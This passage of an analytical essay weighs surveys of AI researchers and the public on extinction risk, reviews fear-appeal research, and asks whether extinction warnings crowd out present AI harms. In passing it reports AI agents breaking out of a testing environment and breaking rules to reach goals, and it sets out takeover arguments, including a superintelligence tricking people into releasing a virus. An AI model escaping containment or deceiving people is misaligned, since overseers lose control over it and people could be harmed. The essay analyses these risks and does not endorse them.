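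Researchers and the public broadly agree on most harms. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list that the Office for National Statistics had used with the British public in 2023, and both groups most often picked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed far more about benefits. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The risks outweighed the benefits according to 28% of the public and 9% of researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public sample only from Britain, but British researchers answered much like the rest.

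O'Donovan and colleagues report that the 1,013 AI experts in Pew Research Center's 2025 study were more optimistic about AI than the American public but shared its wish for more regulation. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. AI Impacts reports that in 2023, 68% of its respondents thought machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Such optimism is therefore poor evidence that the public's fears are foolish.

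The gap between AI researchers and the public may have closed on policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 55% of American adults thought slowing down would be a good thing.

### How far to trust the experts

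Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out the most obvious bias, that people with strong views about the future of AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

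An extreme example of self-selection is the audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard University, who answered almost the same question as the researchers. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with changes to the question and the two years between the surveys. Selection can also work the other way, because people who think AI is a menace may not want a career building it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, for similar reasons.

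It also matters who counts as an expert. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Nearly all of its 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the participants saw a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years without more safeguards. They counted anything that killed over a million people or cost over $100 billion, as a bad hurricane can, so their 10% shouldn't be confused with the 10% in the AI Impacts survey.

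Employers may shape researchers' opinions too, though not consistently in one direction. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than people at frontier laboratories that this automation would lead to explosive growth. In the UCL survey, however, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much. That survey counted companies of any kind as firms, not only frontier laboratories, which may explain the difference.

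Small changes of wording can move experts' forecasts by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than their median date for machines that could do every task better than people. Logically, full automation should follow fairly soon after such machines exist. Estimates of extinction risk vary less with wording, but the experts' inconsistency about timing is a reason to place only moderate trust in their forecasts of what advanced AI will lead to.

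Experts have also underestimated how fast AI is improving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted the length of software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The institute has since concluded from benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that capabilities were improving faster than many experts had anticipated.

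Researchers who misjudged the speed of AI progress may still be right about its danger. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so those who relied on a slow timetable should probably raise their risk estimates. The public expected AI to reach the eight-hour mark, at the same success rate, in 2037, even later than the experts' forecast of 2030. A belief that AI is advancing unusually fast therefore can't easily explain Americans' high estimates of extinction risk.

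Using experts' estimates to decide how worried the public should be is also somewhat circular. A reader commenting on Hanania's essay pointed out that optimistic forecasters may be assuming governments will ban or restrict the technology. If so, a researcher's 5% estimate already includes the effect of other people's alarm, and telling the public to calm down because the risk is only 5% could make the estimate too low.

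### What the record of harm can show

The record supports a good deal of concern about near-term dangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes more frequent and more detailed reports of criminals and other malicious actors using AI for cyberattacks. It also notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards were a precaution and don't show that this harm has already happened.

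The lack of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence against a risk of extinction from AI. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction over ten years, spread evenly, gives each year about a 99% chance of passing safely, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary gives it 100%. A safe year therefore barely favours the sceptic, and it favours them even less if the risk is concentrated in future systems. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist whose estimate of more than 10% set off much of the alarm in September 2026, also said that the risk from current models was low, according to the Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

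Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, regards this as a weakness of the warnings. She told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. She has a point, since nobody can run the experiment, and a forecast that is compatible with every year without a catastrophe can't be proved wrong. But people can check for the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as AI agents breaking rules to reach a goal. The break-in by OpenAI's agents that July was one such step, although the two sides disagree about how much it showed.

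### Do people act as if they were worried?

Most people who expect AI to destroy humanity carry on with their lives. In the YouGov survey described by SmarterArticles, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. One might conclude that those who say they expect extinction don't mean it.

Some people who say they worry about AI probably don't, but using a chatbot is weak evidence of that. A user who gave up chatbots would lose something every day without noticeably changing the risk, just as one driver who gives up her car doesn't noticeably change the climate. People also fear different models from the ones they use. Some of the best-informed people make a similar choice. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high, and still goes to work there. He says he would leave if he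 didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, smartmania.cz reports.

Voting and campaigning would be better tests because they are aimed at collective decisions, and AI ranks low in both. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 study of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking that points to one possible reason. In the study, 55% of participants expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. About 43% were more worried for society than for themselves, and 2.4% were more worried for themselves. Extinction would kill them too, so this gap suggests that most people are worried about something else or haven't connected extinction with their own future.

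Behaviour can show how strongly people hold a belief but not whether they should hold it, because a public that ignores a real danger behaves much like one that ignores an imaginary danger.

### The case that there is too little alarm

Rob Bensinger's fear of undershooting is easier to understand alongside the views of his colleagues at MIRI. The organisation's president, Nate Soares, told Scripps News that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome". Soares and MIRI's cofounder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, give their reasons in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the International Business Times summarises in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). They argue that nothing stops AI from going far beyond human ability, and that developers can't inspect a system's plans because they grow neural networks through training instead of designing them part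 by part. They also argue that the goals developers tried to train into a system will not be the ones that matter once it can rewrite itself.

One can think the public is too calm without sharing MIRI's near-certainty. Hubinger's estimate gives humanity a good chance of surviving, but he says that researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and aren't clearly on track to find one. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. If either man is even roughly right, an issue that 6% of voters put in their top two is badly neglected.

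The weak point is the probability estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it. His conclusion that people should be cautious is sensible, but not knowing how to estimate the risk is not enough to determine whether the number should be 10% or 0.1%.

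People who agree that advanced AI is dangerous can still disagree about whether to campaign for more alarm. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that concern will rise on its own as AI improves, and that campaigning to raise it further could therefore do harm even while it is too low. He takes this to be Bostrom's position. Mowshowitz himself doubts that concern would rise enough if people stopped pushing for it.

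### The case that the alarm is unfounded

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to how readily people believed the warnings of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that Ball considers nothing new, Hubinger supported him, and journalists assumed that people who build AI must know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years promoting, and has come to believe, a myth that brilliant men are creating things no one else can understand. He would rather contest that framing than argue over probabilities.

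This is a good reason not to defer to insiders automatically, but it doesn't refute what they say. A self-serving story can be true, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. The industry also has mixed incentives, because talk of godlike machines may impress investors but also invites regulation.

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he says it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to think that machines will come alive, realise they are being exploited and wipe out humanity. He wants people to concentrate on obvious near-term risks. But his objection doesn't address the stronger argument made by Soares and Hubinger, which requires only a capable system, conscious or not, that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend.

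In *Some of All Fears*, Andrew Sharp (2026) calls anxiety about AI rational but the September conversation "absurd and irresponsible". He argues that each supposed route to disaster has practical barriers: biological weapons are very hard to make, launching nuclear weapons takes several people, and banks keep offline backups. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, similarly told Scripps News that building a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and that the whole process fails if any of these is wrong.

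Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, suggested in the same article that a much smarter AI could trick a human into building and releasing a deadly virus. In disagreements like this one, sceptics typically show that a particular route is difficult, and the worried answer that a superintelligence would find a way round. The barriers are real evidence about systems at or near today's level. The two sides disagree about how much those barriers would slow down a system far cleverer than its opponents, and Sharp is right that many warnings assume people would be powerless to respond.

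He also points out that in 2019 OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. It turned out to be fairly harmless. That should lower confidence in these researchers' warnings, but how much depends on whether they predicted disaster or were being careful with something unfamiliar.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. After a laboratory develops a new capability, someone has to turn it into a product, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. This usually happens slowly, and under safety rules where mistakes have serious consequences. They argue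 that this gives society time to notice and fix problems, so they favour making institutions more resilient over drastic measures to prevent a speculative AI takeover.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey shows that most researchers see AI this way. The survey only partly supports that, because 51% of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. The essay is also more persuasive about how quickly hospitals and banks will adopt AI than about what happens inside an AI company, where staff can use AI to build the next model without waiting for customers to reorganise.

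### Worrying about the wrong things

People with almost opposite views think the public is worried about the wrong things. Critics of the extinction debate, including O'Donovan and colleagues, want attention to go to social harms people already experience. Mowshowitz fears that ordinary politics will focus on concerns that are often real but not central, and lead to the wrong precautions.

The Clearer Thinking study allows a rough test, because its participants rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence was among the twelve concerns that ranked clearly below the top three. The suffering of AI systems ranked last by a wide margin and was the only concern with an average below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

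| Who answered | How | Leading worries |
|---|---|---|
| US adults (Travis M.) | Rated 16 concerns | Misinformation; scams and manipulation; authoritarian control; job losses |
| UK adults (Office for National Statistics, in O'Donovan and colleagues) | Picked from a list | Disinformation; data used without consent; cybercrime; worse customer service |
| AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Picked from the same list | Disinformation; data used without consent; cybercrime; less social interaction |
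| AI researchers (O'Donovan and colleagues) | Own words, one worry | Malicious use; misuse; misinformation; job losses |
| AI risk experts (NDTV) | Delphi study | Dangerous capabilities; AI-assisted weapons; centralised power; false information; the AI race |

These rankings give little support to the idea that talk of extinction had come to dominate public concern, at least by late 2025. People's main worries were about things that already happen, and were similar to those of ordinary AI researchers. The rankings give more support to Mowshowitz's complaint, because specialists in AI risk put dangerous capabilities and weapons near the top, and those hardly feature in the public's lists.

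Respondents had little chance to choose biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, though. Clearer Thinking's 16 concerns included armed drones but neither of these, nor data centres' use of energy and water, and the British list was about effects on people's lives. Although a danger's low rank may reflect public opinion, we can't tell from these surveys how much people worry about dangers left off the lists.

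The ranking also matters less than it seems to, because all 16 concerns correlated positively with one another and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Much of what the study measured was general unease about AI rather than concern specific to each item. Self-reported knowledge of AI made no detectable difference, although only ten participants called themselves experts. Researchers' concerns are similarly broad. When AI Impacts asked them about eleven worrying scenarios in 2023, at least a third thought each one deserved substantial or extreme concern.

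### Disagreements about facts and about caution

Several of these disputes are about facts: whether training will give powerful systems the goals their developers intend, whether physical obstacles will hold up a hostile AI, and how fast AI can speed up its own development. Evidence will probably arrive soonest on the last question. Better evidence could, at least in principle, bring Soares and Sharp closer together on all three.

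Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Another of Hanania's readers argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because either risk should be cut by a few orders of magnitude. But in the illustrative model, the best level of concern is 0.6 out of 10 for a 2% risk and 7.7 for a 17% risk. The model assumes that extinction is a fixed number of times worse than the downsides of caution. If extinction is treated as ten times worse than that relative to those downsides, perhaps because future generations count, the best levels become 8.3 and 10. The reader would then be nearly right, but no survey of AI researchers could show whether extinction should be given the extra weight.

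The same applies to the spread of expert opinion. With the model's original weights, researchers at the lower quartile (1%) should want a concern level of 0, those at the median (10%) a level of 6, and those at the upper quartile (25%) a level of 9. With the heavier weight, even those at the lower quartile should want a level of 6.

One survey asked about risk and tolerance separately. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey. Polls of the public usually ask how big the risk is or what the government should do about it, but not how much risk people would accept and in exchange for what. Without that answer,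 a poll can't show whether someone who wants AI to slow down sees more risk than other people do or is just less willing to accept it.

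## Does moderate fear move people more than strong fear?

Anyone who wants the public to worry more about AI has to decide how frightening to make the warnings. Psychological research gives little support to the common view that moderate fear works best because people ignore mild warnings and avoid terrifying ones. Psychologists have tested this view since the 1950s with fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. Most of the tests concerned health.

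### Teeth and tetanus

In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) gave high-school students one of three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. The versions contained the same information about tooth decay and the same advice, and differed only in how frightening they were. The strongest dwelt on the painful results of neglect. A week later, the mildest version had worked best. The share of students who had moved towards the advice, minus the share who had moved away from it, was 36% for the mildest version, 22% for the moderate version and 8% for the strongest.

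In the experiment that started the search for a best moderate level of fear, messages worked better the less fear they used, so the moderate level was not the best. Janis and Terwilliger (1962) followed it up by showing 31 adults either a mild or a strong warning about smoking. They concluded that strong fear motivates people to build up resistance to the message.

Leventhal and his colleagues got the opposite result. According to *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, they persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with very frightening messages than with milder ones. Another team couldn't properly repeat the dental experiment because its Air Force recruits were about equally unafraid of every version. In *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Boster and Mongeau trace the modern debate to contradictions like these.

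Janis later proposed an upside-down U-shaped curve that could explain both results. By this account, fear motivates people up to a point, beyond which they protect themselves by disengaging, avoiding the subject or finding fault with the message. The dental students were already past the peak, while the Yale seniors hadn't reached it. But almost any pair of results fits such a curve if nobody knows where the peak is. A message that one team considers moderate may be mild by another team's standards, so a proper test needs at least three levels of fear within the same study.

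### Fear needs a remedy

Leventhal had a different explanation. He thought people respond to a warning by trying to control the danger and their own fear at the same time. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, built on this in the 1990s with her extended parallel process model. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, which reports a trial of warnings about alcohol, describes her model as one of the field's most widely applied theories.

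In Witte's model, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If either seems trivial, she ignores the warning. Otherwise she becomes afraid, and the fear makes her consider whether a response would work and whether she could carry it out (efficacy). If she believes both, she tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If she doubts either, she tries to control her fear instead. She may deny the risk, avoid the subject or get angry with whoever brought it up.

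If a warning has failed, Janis would make it less frightening, whereas Witte would keep the fear and offer a better remedy. In her model, fear does harm only when it exceeds people's confidence that they can do something about the threat. There is no single best level of fear, because the amount people can use rises with that confidence.

### What 248 samples show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. In each study, one group received a frightening message and a comparison group received a milder one or none. On average, the frightened group moved 0.29 standard deviations further towards the recommended view or behaviour, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.35. This effect is fairly small. It puts the typical recipient of the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, compared with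 50% if the message had no effect.

Only 21 of the samples came from studies with several levels of fear, which are needed to test the curve. Strong messages did 0.05 standard deviations worse than moderate ones, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that the effect of fear levels off, so making a moderately frightening message more frightening neither helps nor hurts.

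| Idea | Prediction | What Tannenbaum and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| More fear always persuades more | Strong fear beats moderate fear | No detectable difference (−0.05) |
| Inverted U | Moderate fear beats strong fear | No detectable difference (−0.05) |
| Fear backfires without efficacy | Messages that don't address efficacy have a negative effect | Positive effect (0.21) |
| Efficacy makes fear more persuasive | Messages that address efficacy have a larger effect | Larger effect (0.43 against 0.21) |

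The test of the curve has a wide confidence interval, from −0.34 to 0.24. At the lower end, strong fear would cancel out the whole average benefit of a fear appeal, so a real inverted U is still possible. But the individual results show no sign of one. Nine samples favoured strong fear, ten favoured moderate fear and two showed no difference. One of the ten, made up of previously vaccinated people in a 1965 study by Leventhal and colleagues, had an extreme result of −2.58. Without it, the simple average of the samples changes from −0.06 to +0.06. The best available test doesn't support recommending moderate fear on the grounds that strong fear backfires.

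The evidence on efficacy is better. Messages that assured people the remedy would work, or that they could manage it, had about twice the effect of messages that didn't. Those messages may have differed in other ways, so experiments that varied efficacy within a single study are more informative. In a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella, with nearly 280 people in each comparison, fear had no effect when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). But in another 2009 experiment, by Ordoñana and colleagues, fear had much the same effect with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59), though that experiment had far fewer people.

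For AI, the most useful finding would be how strong fear affects people who doubt the remedy. Only three of the 21 samples that compare strong with moderate fear are divided by efficacy, and all three come from a 1966 experiment by Chu. Strong fear had its biggest advantage where efficacy was lowest (1.06), the opposite of what Witte's model predicts. One group of 225 people can't settle the question, and confident advice about it has little evidence behind it.

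### When warnings fail

Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire on average, but individual studies do find backfires. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which images of sick children, meant to promote vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* adds that defensive reactions may be most common among the people at greatest risk. Anxious people may also react worse. In a 1954 paper, Janis and Feshbach divided students by anxiety and found that fear did more harm among the anxious ones (−0.68) than among the calm ones (−0.14).

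Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give such cases. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Kok and colleagues argue that fear appeals work only in very rare cases, but other researchers have disputed this at length. Even where fear works, other approaches may work better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites an analysis of 93 studies in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease persuaded people more than messages about the losses from failing to prevent it.

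Fear also changes what people think more easily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one study measured behaviour. It concerned tetanus, the disease Leventhal had used at Yale to show the power of fear. People who saw a frightening flipchart were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw the same information without the fear appeal.

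### Warnings about AI

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct advice on AI warnings, which is that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they want the public to demand stronger AI policy.

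A survey on October 20 and 21, 2025, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the messages in each set that made them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

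This is decent evidence about what Americans found compelling that autumn, nine months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment. It doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. The method ranks messages against each other, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people. The researchers had no control group that saw no message, and they didn't measure whether anyone signed anything or contacted anyone. Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could pull down its average. Mental health would have averaged zero, the middle of the scale, without its unpopular message about an AI therapist.

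The test is also weak evidence about how much fear is best, because the themes differ in familiarity, immediacy and plausibility as well as in severity. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that stressed risk did better than ones that relied on consensus or told a vivid story, which suggests that fear was not what put people off.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain why extinction did poorly partly with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with AI. Their own results cast some doubt on it, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet came third, ahead of inequality and mental health. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory and found support for none. One result does weakly support the theory. When researchers measured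 the outcome on the same day, messages that mentioned death still worked, but had about half the effect of those that didn't (0.16 against 0.34).

The 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear war, is another awkward case. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list it among films that mobilised the public. They argue that it worked because people remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has experienced an AI takeover. This is plausible, but if unfamiliarity is what keeps people from taking extinction seriously, that obstacle may shrink as they see AI systems misbehave.

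The second half of their advice has the least evidence. They hope that pressure over jobs and children will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe, but they admit that campaigns could get no further than age limits for chatbots. Even jobs, the most popular theme, may not create this pressure, because people in their focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

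### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, based on his book. Its message is about as frightening as any that people hear about AI risk. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the surveys that Kestin and Soares gave the audience before and after the event.

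Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from around 50% to around 70%, while the mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%. Most (61%) didn't change their answer, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less.

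| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If very strong fear reliably drove people into denial, some of the newcomers should have lowered their estimates, but none did. However, people who can't bear the subject don't go to talks about it. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates asked about the same statement in 2024. The avoidance that Janis and Witte describe would mostly have happened among people who stayed away, or perhaps among the 40 who answered the first survey but not the second.

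After Soares's talk, agreement that the risk should be a priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. There was no comparison group, so social pressure may explain part of the rise, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The survey didn't measure whether people would do anything about the risk. The result shows that a frightening case can persuade willing listeners, but not how different levels of fear would affect the public.

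Experiments at the University of Zurich exposed randomly chosen participants to warnings of catastrophe, but they tested whether the warnings distracted people from present harms. To test how the strength of a warning matters, researchers would need to randomly assign people to read about the same AI danger in mild, moderate or severe terms, with half of each group also reading about a specific remedy. They would then have to measure worry, policy support and some real action, such as writing to a legislator, preferably weeks later. If Witte is right, the severe version should be the most effective of the three among people who read about the remedy, but the least effective among the rest.

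### From personal health to politics

A student who fears tooth decay can brush her teeth, which will help even if nobody else does, but a voter who fears advanced AI can only support measures that other people have to adopt and enforce. She can easily sign a petition, but she may reasonably doubt that it will change what an AI company builds. The two halves of efficacy, being able to act and expecting the action to work, usually go together in health campaigns, but here she may have only the first. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who felt he could do nothing about AI, is in the position where Witte's model predicts denial or avoidance.

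The lesson about efficacy probably carries over to AI, but it is harder to apply because nobody can promise that an international agreement on AI would hold, whereas health campaigners can truthfully say that a vaccine works. A campaigner who overstates an agreement's chances may lose people's trust. She can instead name a particular decision, say who could make it and explain why pressure on them might work. Campaigners therefore have a psychological reason to follow Zvi Mowshowitz's suggestion and look for better responses, apart from the good those responses would do.

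The weak effect of fear on behaviour matters less in politics than in health. A favourable attitude to toothbrushing doesn't protect people's teeth unless they brush, but an opinion given to a pollster can influence a government even if the person never does anything else. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for one-off actions (0.43) as for repeated ones (0.21). A frightening message should therefore be better at getting a signature or a single phone call than at sustaining years of campaigning.

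The most relevant results in the meta-analysis come from the 13 samples on the environment and society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.45, so the true effect could be close to zero. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, a threat to the listener's family was persuasive (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost no effect (0.01) and a threat to the listener himself backfired (−0.52). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 men, so these estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with the AI message test, in which messages about children did well.

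COVID-19 is a closer parallel to AI risk than tooth decay is, because it involved both personal precautions and government restrictions. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* cites a study in which people with more fearful personalities were readier to accept restrictions. This suggests that fear can increase support for collective measures as well as personal ones, although having a fearful personality is different from being frightened by a message.

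Real warnings also reach people differently from experimental ones. In nearly 200 of the 248 samples, researchers measured the result on the day people saw the message, and the average participant was about 23. The public hears about AI for years, from sources that contradict one another. Repetition could numb people or make an unfamiliar danger easier to imagine, and we can't learn which from studies of a single exposure.

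Even if strong fear persuades as well as moderate fear, it doesn't follow that the public should be as frightened as possible. In fear-appeal studies, a message succeeds when people follow its advice, and in health the advice is usually sound. Nick Bostrom worries that too much fear might lead people to follow bad advice, such as a call for a permanent ban. A frightening warning could contribute to that even if it never made people less likely to follow its advice.

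## Does worry about extinction crowd out worry about present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings are more concerned about the attention the warnings may draw away from present harms than about how frightening the warnings are. AI already makes biased decisions, spreads misinformation and threatens some people's jobs.

Critics pressed this objection hardest in 2023, after several open letters about AI catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial from that year in the journal Nature, which told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, made the same argument in Scientific American. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.

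Some critics add that AI companies benefit from worry about extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead point to enormous future dangers, which make present harms look small and make the companies seem like the only ones able to control their own machines. He doesn't think they needed to conspire. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, who in September 2023 repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

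That sequence doesn't show that the warning caused the retreat, since she could have wanted a weaker law for economic reasons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds this gap in several versions of the objection. A critic has to show both that talk of extinction caused some effect, such as more investment in AI, and that this effect took attention away from present harms. ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the alarm. But the paper accepts that warnings could distract people if they are very abstract, concern only systems that don't exist yet and explicitly play down current harms.

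### The finite pool of worry

A psychological version of the objection is the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat leaves less of it for old ones. Researchers first developed the hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which the 2008 recession appeared to displace concern about climate change.

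The COVID-19 pandemic offered a much harder test, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry at once. Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. They used four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, and three didn't change detectably. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% of respondents chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. School strikes and Australian wildfires had been in the news between the two surveys, and may have hidden some crowding out by raising concern about climate change.

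Climate change did make up a smaller share of what people posted online during the pandemic. Tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% of British tweets in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that the typical daily share of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States dropped from 0.25% to 0.05%. The number of these links also fell, so the drop wasn't only due to more posts about the virus. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

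Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China for *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As people worried more about COVID-19, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier poster on the same research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that people whose worry about the virus grew also tended to worry more about the climate. The team concluded that attention is limited but worry probably isn't. The wider evidence is mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, for example, cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

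These findings suggest that people could keep worrying about biased AI while hearing and talking about it less. That would still matter, because salience is the part of concern that puts an issue on the political agenda. But extinction and bias are both about AI, so they are more closely related than the virus and the climate. In the 2020 poster, attention to climate change and terrorism fell as attention to COVID-19 rose, but attention to unemployment and the economy increased because the pandemic was making both worse. A story about extinction might similarly lead readers to other stories about AI, though the connection is looser because extinction risk doesn't cause bias in the way that lockdowns caused unemployment.

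### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part only once. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

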